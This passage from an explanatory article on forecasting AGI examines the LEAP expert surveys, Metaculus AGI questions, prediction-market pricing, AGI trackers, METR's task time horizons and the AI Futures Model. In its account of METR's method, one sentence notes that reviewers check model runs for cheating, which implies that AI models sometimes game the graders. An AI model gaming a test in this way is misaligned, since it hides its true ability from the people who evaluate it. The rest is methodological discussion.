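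titotal was criticizing a question from Wave 1, which had a worse problem. It asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, and the average expert's answer was 23%. The Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid anyway, would have given the same answer. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question. The Institute corrected the paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, while maintaining that the error had no large effect on its findings. The Wave 8 question does ask for a probability, so it avoids this confusion.

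The question still depends on a panel that may no longer exist when it is needed. The Institute has promised monthly surveys for at least three years, but the question runs until 2100.

### The missing 20%

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The Institute's heading for these results gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" without stating this assumption, so a reader would naturally take it to mean a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. The dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not come this century, so each probability has to be multiplied by 0.8, which makes the chance by 2050 about 40%.

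| | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the overall median falls around 2057 if the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which means an overall chance of about 40% by that year.

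These overall figures are approximations, because they treat the group's median answers as if one person had given them all. Suppose one expert gives AGI an 80% chance this century and, if it comes, a 20% chance that it comes by 2050. A second expert gives 50% and 50%, and a third gives 95% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own answers gives chances of AGI by 2050 of 16%, 25% and 86%, so the median is 25%. With other answers, multiplying the medians could just as easily give a figure that is too low. The Institute could remove this error by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

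Leaving out the condition also makes the panel look closer to the AI Impacts survey than it is. The researchers in that survey gave HLMI an even chance by 2042, eight years before 2050 but 15 years before 2057. The gap is surprising, since LEAP's milestone leaves out physical work and its panelists answered 16 months later, after further progress in AI. The two groups contain different people, and LEAP's requirements of commercial availability and top-level performance may explain some of the gap. The wording may also matter, because LEAP's definition refers to "every" non-physical occupation, and AI Impacts got much later dates when it asked about occupations than when it asked about tasks.

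Summaries of other waves have drawn similar complaints. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects that the Institute's post on Wave 5 presented the results very differently from the full report. Good Judgment is not neutral, since it maintains the list of superforecasters and the post was about AI systems overtaking them.

### The same people, nine months later

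LEAP repeated a question for the first time in Wave 8. The question, first asked in the summer of 2025, was how much AI would affect society by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by impact. Credit cards are at level 7, a technology of the decade. Electricity is at level 8, a technology of the century, agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10. Each panelist assigned probabilities to the levels, which together give an expected level for that panelist.

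| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These averages cover only people who answered both times, 264 of them experts or superforecasters, so newcomers cannot have caused the change. The average shifted only slightly, but 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one. An AI Impacts-style survey would miss most of these changes because it could compare only the averages. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%, and that level replaced "technology of the decade" as the superforecasters' most common choice.

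Dropout and members' influence on one another can both skew a panel's results. The 264 people are about two thirds of the experts and superforecasters who took part in the first three waves, and those who left may have changed their minds differently. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 levels, perhaps because both groups were responding to the same advances in AI. But the Institute publishes its results, so the superforecasters could also have seen the experts' forecasts and moved towards them.

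The rise of 0.20 shows that expectations increased, but it is unclear by how much. The scale is only roughly logarithmic, and deciding whether AI is more like electricity or agriculture is a matter of judgment. The rise can't be converted into a number of years, and LEAP had no earlier AGI date to compare with the one from Wave 8.

### A year's progress in three weeks

Panelists also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which they could check much sooner. It is the length of software task that an AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

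On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year, and it covered more than four fifths of the increase that the median expert had expected by then. One model's result on one benchmark is weak evidence about AGI in the 2050s, but it suggests that many panelists were underestimating the pace of progress in software.

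Their longer forecast for the same benchmark looks odd beside the shorter one. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes another one and a quarter doublings, yet the experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, which implies about three years per doubling. The superforecasters' date was 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown. Some experts may have had good reasons to expect progress to slow. Others may have chosen 2030 because it sounded like a reasonable year for AI to do a full day's work.

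### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The public's median date for the eight-hour horizon was 2037, seven years after the experts' and nine after the superforecasters'. Since the panel began, the public has generally expected less from AI than the experts have. In 2025, the public's median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, while the experts' was 18%. To check whether careless answers could explain such differences, Murphy and colleagues looked at how accurate the same people had been in other studies. Those who had been more accurate did not consistently expect faster or slower progress than the rest.

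Superforecasters' forecasts are much closer to those of experts. In the first three waves, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts did. By Wave 8 they gave earlier median dates for both the eight-hour horizon and AGI, though they still expected slightly less impact by 2040. Superforecasters' record on other subjects is not a strong reason to prefer their AGI date. In an earlier tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on near-term questions, and that both had underestimated AI progress.

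Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers also gave similar forecasts in the first three waves. The disagreement is mostly between individuals rather than between these groups. Murphy and colleagues attributed about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts to differences between people and about half to the uncertainty each person expressed.

The published highlights of the next two waves contain no new AGI date. In Wave 9, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, panelists estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports medians of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public, whose lower expectations of AI thus extend to the harm it might do.

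In Wave 10, which ran from June 16 to July 7, panelists forecast what would follow if AI progressed slowly or rapidly by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 in this scenario, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. That is a large increase, but modest given that these economies would have had such AI for 20 years.

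## Metaculus, prediction markets and AGI dashboards

LEAP surveys a chosen panel on set dates, while Metaculus lets anyone with an account forecast at any time. The website continuously shows the combined forecast, so journalists can always quote a current AGI date. That date comes from the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which about 1,800 people have answered. The question will stay open until December 2199 unless a qualifying system appears first.

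### The four conditions

To qualify, one AI system has to be able to do all of the following:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with the AI and with people, and try to work out which is which. The judges must ask questions designed to expose the machine.
- Follow ordinary instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, using suitable robot hardware.
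- Average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions in many subjects, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, counting only one answer to each.

The system should be integrated enough to explain its exam answers, for example, or report on its progress while it builds the car, so a bundle of specialized programs would not count.

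The exam condition is no longer an obstacle, since leading models were averaging above 90% by the end of 2024, and it has also become easier. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a betting website's copy of the question, uses an older text that also requires at least 75% in every subject. The Metaculus page of March 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, omits that requirement. AI companies seldom report scores on APPS any more, but models that can finish a day's software work should manage its short interview problems.

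The Turing test is harder to judge. Companies usually train their chatbots to say that they are AI, so someone would have to prepare a model to impersonate a person, then find skilled judges and give them two hours each. This condition could be delayed as much by a lack of interest in running the test as by models' inability to pass it.

The model car requirement is the most likely to delay the question's resolution, but robots are improving quickly. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes Anthropic's tests of whether its general-purpose models could control a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do any of the tasks alone, and people working with it needed 181 minutes for the whole set. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one of them without help in under ten minutes. It failed to move a ball into position, and building a model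 car mostly involves handling objects. Still, Metaculus requires only one successful demonstration, regardless of how many attempts come before it.

Even that demonstration may be unnecessary, because the question can resolve in three ways. Someone can show a system meeting every condition, a system's developers can credibly state that it would meet them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. A vague announcement is not enough. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, so neither was claiming that a system met the four conditions.

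80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes the conditions as both too strict and too loose. AI could be doing most remote work years before it meets the robotics condition. But none of the conditions tests whether a system can carry out long projects or have original scientific ideas, so a system could pass all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs. A review summarized in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting AGI* also makes that second criticism. The model car requirement could also make this question an exception to Sarma and colleagues' view that narrow criteria lead to earlier forecast dates.

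### The easier question

A companion question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), has four conditions that a typical college-educated person should find easy. Again, a single system has to meet them all:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, an award offered by a chatbot competition that no longer runs.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a machine can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
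- Match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages.
- Learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

By early 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, thought that only the Atari game condition remained unmet, according to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*. But he credited GPT-3 with meeting the pronoun condition and GPT-4 with meeting the SAT condition, and the question requires one system to meet them all. He also treated the Turing test as passed. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) had called that the hardest condition, because it is the only one in which people try to make the machine fail. One version of the SAT condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. That is hard to check for models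 trained on much of the internet, and most of them probably don't meet it.

In December 2024, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* showed a median date of December 11, 2026. By late October 2025, the median was October 17, 2027. Weak AGI was still forecast to be two years away, although AI had improved a great deal in between. One possible reason is that forecasters were waiting for somebody to run the required tests, which include a 1984 video game that companies have little to gain from teaching their newest models.

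### How the forecasts become one date

For a question about a date, Metaculus asks each person for a whole probability curve. It averages the heights of everyone's latest curves, much as AI Impacts does, and displays the resulting median date. The main difference is that newer forecasts get more weight. Number the forecasts from 1 for the oldest up to N for the newest. In the formula Metaculus has used, the weight of forecast n is proportional to

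e^√n

This strongly favors recent forecasts. With 1,800 forecasts, the newest 57 or so carry half the total weight, and the newest 200 carry more than 90%. Someone who last forecast in 2021 has practically no influence. The page shows 1,800 forecasters, but the displayed date mostly reflects the 200 or so who most recently submitted or renewed a forecast.

Giving recent forecasts more weight makes sense because old ones miss recent news, but it also means the date can move without anyone changing their mind. A podcast might send new users to the site, or a few old users might reaffirm forecasts they made long ago, which makes those forecasts count as new. The community forecast can also move when people withdraw. In Metaculus's example of a yes-or-no question, Alex says 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the community forecast is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it falls to 50%, although Alex and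 Cedar haven't changed their minds.

The date also depends on how carefully people read the question. Forecasters who go by the title will think about AGI in general, while those who read the conditions will think about whether a robot can assemble a toy Ferrari. If 60 people reread the conditions after seeing a popular comment, their revised forecasts could move the date by years without any news about AI.

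Metaculus leaves AI forecasters out of the community forecast by default, an exclusion that is becoming more significant as they improve. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that the best AI forecasters now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions. Researchers have yet to establish how well they do on less conventional questions, such as those about AGI that may stay open for decades.

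### From 2070 to the early 2030s

| When the forecast stood | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | About 2070 | |
| Early 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | |
| March 15, 2026 | | September 2032 | |

The latest dated forecast available is from March 2026, on a page that Longterm Wiki preserves. It predates GPT-6 Astra by about six months, so it is not a reliable guide to the crowd's view in November or December 2026.

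During 2025, the crowd came to expect AGI later and became less certain about when it would arrive. The median moved about three years later, and the gap between the 25% and 75% dates grew from 11.5 years to nearly 17. Most accounts of this history describe only the fall in forecasts from 50 years away to a few, but the 2025 reversal is at least as informative.

The passage of time can explain some of that delay, even without bad news. Suppose a forecaster held the early 2025 curve and was sure, by October 2026, that no existing system qualified. Once she removed the 25% for that period, as in the Kokotajlo example, her new median would be the date at which the old curve reached 62.5%. If the probability is spread evenly between 2030 and 2038, that date is around 2034, four years later than her old median. But by October 2025 she would have had less probability to remove, so the passage of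 time probably explains only part of the shift up to then.

(Being sure is harder than it sounds. The question resolves to the date when someone first publicly described the qualifying system, even if the judgment that it qualifies comes later. A model released in 2026 could therefore turn out to have been the answer, and a curve that gives some probability to the recent past isn't necessarily out of date.)

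Other crowds have given very different answers to nearly the same question. 80,000 Hours cites 33 superforecasters who in 2022 gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048. A year later, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records and more interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, so part of the gap reflects new evidence, but the choice of forecasters must also have mattered. Metaculus users seem to resemble Samotsvety more, since people already interested in AI are more likely to seek out a question about it.

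Metaculus has a good record on ordinary questions. On those that resolved in 2021, the community forecast had an average squared error of 0.108, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. This is a reason to trust Metaculus on next year's inflation or elections, but it is much weaker support for a forecast about an unprecedented event. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the skill transfers.

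### What a market price includes

Metaculus users state probabilities and earn scores. People often call the site a prediction market, but users of a prediction market buy and sell contracts. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so observers read a price of 40 cents as a 40% chance. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket stake real money, while those on Manifold use a play currency called mana.

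Reading the price as a probability works well when the event is a week away, but badly when the money is tied up for years. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035, nine years from now, and a trader could safely earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar received in nine years is worth 1/1.04⁹ today, or about 70 cents. If she thinks the chance is 50%, the "yes" contract is worth 0.5 × 70, or 35 cents, to her, and so is the "no" contract, which pays $1 if AGI does not arrive. The two contracts together cost about $1, so she would buy "no" only if "yes" cost at least 65 cents. If "yes" costs between 35 and 65 cents, she does better by keeping her money in the bank.

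| Trader's probability | Buys "yes" below | Buys "no" when "yes" is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 cents | 37 cents |
| 50% | 35 cents | 65 cents |
| 90% | 63 cents | 93 cents |

If every trader thought AGI had a 10% chance, the contract's price could still stay at 30 cents, and none of them would have a financial reason to correct it. A newspaper that treated the price as a probability would then report a 30% chance.

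The calculation assumes that traders hold their contracts to the end, but they can sell early if enough people are trading. An exchange can also shrink the gap by paying interest on stakes. Betting against AGI is less attractive than betting on it because a "no" contract cannot pay until 2035 is over, while a "yes" contract pays as soon as AGI arrives. However, someone who expects AGI to cause either catastrophe or enormous wealth might see little use for a few extra dollars afterwards, and so not bet on it even if they think it is coming.

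Thin trading makes all of this worse. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question had only 23 traders when it showed an expected date in 2036. That date was later than the Metaculus one, but Manifold was showing an average and Metaculus a median, so the two could differ even if the forecasters agreed completely. Another Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, stood at 76% with seven traders. With so few traders, one determined person can set the price. Sarma and colleagues worry that wealthy traders with stakes in AI companies might do this on real-money markets to influence what people believe about AGI.

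### What the contracts pay out on

A real-money exchange needs an outcome that its staff can verify without having to judge what counts as intelligence. Kalshi and Polymarket have therefore offered contracts on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. These contracts are far easier to settle than a question with Metaculus's four conditions, but they depend on a company's statement. OpenAI could build AGI without saying so, or announce it early for commercial reasons, and traders have to allow for both.

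Brockman's remark shows that even an announcement can be hard to recognize. He is OpenAI's president, but he was giving a personal opinion. He also called the release the beginning of "the AGI era", and Live Science attributed that claim to the company in its headline, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Whether a contract paid out could depend on whether its rules required a formal company statement, so a trader who had predicted the technology perfectly could still lose money.

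Manifold users write their own questions, so the definition of AGI varies between markets. *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses the ten-domain definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which deliberately leaves out specialized economic skills. Another market, on whether the Metaculus question is too weak, will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that satisfies the Metaculus question AGI.

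Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* attracted 268 traders and at one point stood at 29%. Its creator took the idea from Metaculus but made the outcome depend on agreement among "industry experts". Traders disagreed about what the market's price represented. One bet "no" because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system, while another refused to accept the terms because they considered industry experts biased.

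### Trackers, charts and countdowns

Most people who see these forecasts never visit the original question. They see a chart or counter based on them, parts of which can go out of date. The 80,000 Hours article gives the February 2026 Metaculus forecast as a 25% chance by 2029, but its summary table still shows the January 2025 figure of 2027. The table dates the older figure correctly, but anyone who copied only the year would be off by two years.

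In *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, plotted how 15 forecasts changed between about 2023 and April 2026. Thirteen come from individuals, including Kokotajlo and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other two come from Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. Each forecast has a median and an approximate range, so readers can see both how unsure each forecaster is and how much they disagree.

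The definitions match only loosely. The title refers to all cognitive labor, but the common definition requires only that *most* purely cognitive labor can be automated with better quality, speed and cost than people. Requiring all tasks instead of most can add decades to a forecast. Schwarz admits that applying the definition to some of the forecasters is "a bit of a stretch". Metaculus is an obvious example, since its question requires a robot to build a model car and does not mention cost. The chart also rounds the forecasts to four points in time, which moves some January 2026 forecasts into "late 2025".

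These compromises matter less for the chart's main purpose, showing the direction of change. A forecast based on an odd definition can still be compared with the same person's earlier forecast if the definition hasn't changed. Most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, several moved them later during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. But Schwarz included only people who had published at least two precise forecasts, and people who publish an update have usually changed their minds, so the chart can't show how many others saw the same evidence and kept their forecasts.

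Schwarz explains that forecasters who can predict which way their own forecasts will move should move them now. They would therefore be mistaken to extend the lines on such a chart and conclude that next year's forecasts will be earlier still. He admits, though, that he feels he knows which way his own forecast will move next.

The consultancy AIMultiple has a much larger collection, which it advertises as an analysis of 10,000 predictions. Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, updated in November 2026, combines 11 surveys of more than 6,000 people with the views of 18 AI researchers and with community forecasts. It defines AGI as matching human cognitive abilities across all tasks, but describes its chart as showing the expected year of the "singularity", a term that usually means runaway progress after AGI. According to an explanation preserved on Longterm Wiki, an earlier version of the chart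 plotted a weighted average of the predicted years within each category of source. Very late answers and answers of "never" can easily distort such an average.

AIMultiple's summary of 10,000 predictions says that AGI will arrive between the late 2020s and early 2030s and that most experts consider it inevitable. The range is far too narrow for the evidence and excludes the central dates of both the latest AI Impacts survey and LEAP, though the number of predictions could lead readers to trust it.

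Countdown pages give no date. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, by the AI commentator Alan D. Thompson, shows one percentage for how much of the way to AGI has been covered. Thompson sets the figure by his own judgment of which developments count, rather than by pooling forecasts. His definition of AGI requires a body. He argues, for example, that the physicist Stephen Hawking had two decades of full use of his senses and limbs before his illness, and that intelligence tests for children involve handling blocks. His definition is closer to that of Metaculus than to that of FutureSearch, whose milestone covers only cognitive work.

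A progress counter at 90% doesn't mean that AGI has a 90% chance of arriving, or that the last 10% will take a ninth as long as the first 90%. The counter also has no range, so visitors can't see how unsure its author is. *Frontier Watch* proposes a similar number, a "Singularity Index" from 0 to 1 that combines measures of AI capability with expert judgment. Its author wants to keep the estimate free of the financial incentives that affect companies' claims about AGI, and is recruiting outside experts to supply scores. More judges would make the index less dependent on one person's opinion, but converting a reading of 0.6 into a year would still require a forecast of the speed of progress.

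## From a coding benchmark to a date: METR and the AI Futures Model

To turn a measure of AI's present abilities into a date, forecasters need to know how fast those abilities are growing. Many use METR's time horizons, the task lengths that LEAP's panelists also tried to predict. These have grown fairly steadily for years. The AI Futures Project's much more elaborate model uses this trend and others to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, the AI a company would choose over its human software engineers.

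### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work. Hearing that a model usually manages tasks that take a skilled person an hour gives a better idea of what it could do in an office than hearing that it scored 70% on a test.

METR first times people on the tasks it gives to AI. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses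 an expert's estimate.

The AI then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and correct the scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the AI's chance of success to the length of the task. For a task of length t, the chance is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the AI's passes and failures. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for an 80% chance gives

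80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

In February 2026, METR measured a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, which is close to METR's estimate. A steeper curve with a β of 1 would give three hours. A headline could therefore correctly give the same model's horizon as 12 hours or 1.2 hours, depending on the success rate used.

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is the time a person would need for the task. The AI is usually several times faster on tasks it can do. Its 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not its chance on each one. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that its two-hour tasks resemble two hours of work by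 a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would need less time.

### A test that the best models have nearly outgrown

In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228. Most test software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and 66 are very short. There are 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human completion times for only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

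The best models now complete most of the tasks, so few are left to show how much better one model is than another. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. When METR added the Mythos preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours is in a range where METR has more tasks, but an 80% horizon depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

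In an experiment by METR (2026), a researcher altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results were better, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. This is because the logistic curve allows almost no failures on very short tasks. When a model does fail a few, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, so it drops below 80% sooner and below 50% later. In a separate test, the researcher left out the tasks that METR had made public. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done unusually well on five public research problems.

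The human completion times add to the uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that stretches all task lengths by the same factor also multiplies every model's horizon by that factor, so it does not change the growth rate. The growth rate would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to better workers, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data from METR. Unless that happened, the trend is considerably more reliable than any single horizon.

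METR has since added harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, reports METR's latest evaluations of public models. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker where a task calls for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. METR's original chart showed a doubling time of seven months, not the four months Newsroom America attributes to it. The four-month figure fits only more recent models.

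### How the target changes the date

If an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours doubles every D months, the number of months until it reaches a target is

D × log₂(target / 3.1)

The logarithm counts the doublings. A working month of 167 hours is 5.8 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 9.3. Counting from May 2026 gives these dates:

| 80% horizon needed | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
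|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 5.8 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| 2,000 hours | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |

The dates span three and a half years, although all four start from the same measurement.

No experiment has shown what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon required from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, so this change of opinion alone brings the date forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 11 months if it doubles every seven.

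An error in the starting point changes the dates less. If the true horizon in May was twice METR's estimate, every date in the table moves earlier by one doubling time, which is four or seven months.

The doubling time is harder to estimate because it depends on which models the trend includes. In METR's January data, it was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. These figures are for 50% horizons, but METR finds very similar trends at 80%. At those rates, the horizon would take about 60, 40 or 27 months to grow from 3.1 to 2,000 hours.

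A few months of new data may not settle which rate is right. A horizon of 3.1 hours in May would reach 6.2 hours in December 2026 if it doubled every seven months, and 10.4 hours if it doubled every four. The second figure is 1.7 times the first, and Opus 4.6's 50% horizon changed by the same factor when METR left out the public tasks.

In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. It was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 by year-end, but she went higher in case progress had sped up. Within weeks METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she decided her forecast had been much too conservative.

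The choice of tasks can matter even more than the choice of trend. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. It expected horizons closer to hours or days at 90% reliability. Horizons may be much shorter for messier work, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google already show this.

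### Will the doublings get faster?

The dates in the table assume that every doubling takes as long as the one before. Some forecasters expect each doubling to be quicker than the last, which would make the trend faster than exponential, or superexponential. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before it. The number of months needed for n doublings is then

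4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9)

A horizon of one working year now takes 25 months to reach instead of 37. A horizon of ten working years takes 30 months instead of 51, so the assumption matters more for distant targets. The formula never exceeds 40 months, however large n is, so the horizon would become infinite in September 2029.

An AI would have an infinite horizon if it could reliably complete any project that skilled people can, however long, because there would be no task length at which its success rate fell to 80%. An exponential trend never reaches an infinite horizon, so anyone who expects AI to get there has to expect growth to become faster than exponential eventually. It's also plausible that an AI able to manage a one-year project already has most of the skills for a two-year project, while going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks might require new ones.

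The early data do not support a superexponential trend. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR compared several curves, including a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential curve fit much better. Growth since 2024 has been more than twice as fast as the trend since 2019, but a single switch to a faster steady rate would produce the same pattern. Companies had started to spend much more on reinforcement learning, a form of training that works especially well for coding because a program can check the answers. That spending can't grow faster than their total budgets forever, so its effect on the trend may be temporary.

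The scale could also explain some of the acceleration. METR's method assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

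By METR's estimates, 50% horizons rose from under four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to an hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025. On Fithian's scale, even a steady improvement in ability would have made the horizon rise quickly during those two years. But Fithian found a roughly constant relationship between ability and horizon above 30 minutes, so this effect can't explain the rise from one hour to 12 over the following year. That rise is better evidence of a faster trend, though METR measured it with a task set that was running out of hard tasks.

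### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model tracks effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, instead of extending a trend directly over time. If a better algorithm lets a company reach the same ability with half the computation, effective compute doubles even if the company adds no chips. The advantage over a simple trend line is that the model can project slower progress if companies build fewer data centers and faster progress if AI begins to help with research.

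The project displays capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, the conversion is

ECI = a + b × log(effective compute)

The project chose a and b so that the leading score was 161 in August 2026 and rising by 15 points a year. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points.

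The most important part of the model is a feedback loop. As AI takes over more of the coding, algorithms improve faster, which raises effective compute and produces better AI. Later, AI also takes over "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments. Computing power and human staff are projected separately and used as inputs, and both grow more slowly in later years.

Each author supplies a probability distribution for each of the many uncertain quantities in this loop. The program draws a value from each distribution, runs the loop forward and records when the Automated Coder arrives, then repeats the process many times. The model's probability for a given date is the share of these simulated futures in which the Automated Coder has arrived by then. With the inputs of Brendan Halstead, one of the three authors, that share was about 70% for January 2030 and nearly 90% for January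 2035. Running more simulations would make the shares more precise, but it wouldn't correct a badly guessed distribution.

New evidence can also make the forecast less certain. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that if the Automated Coder looks further away than expected, the model spreads its probability over more years, partly because growth in computing power and staff will have slowed by then.

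### Three ways to locate the Automated Coder

The model still needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder would take. At first this estimate was based only on METR's time horizon. In August 2026, Halstead, Kokotajlo and their colleague Eli Lifland added two alternatives, coding uplift and revenue. Each of them weighted the three methods, and the program combined the results. Coding uplift got the most weight.

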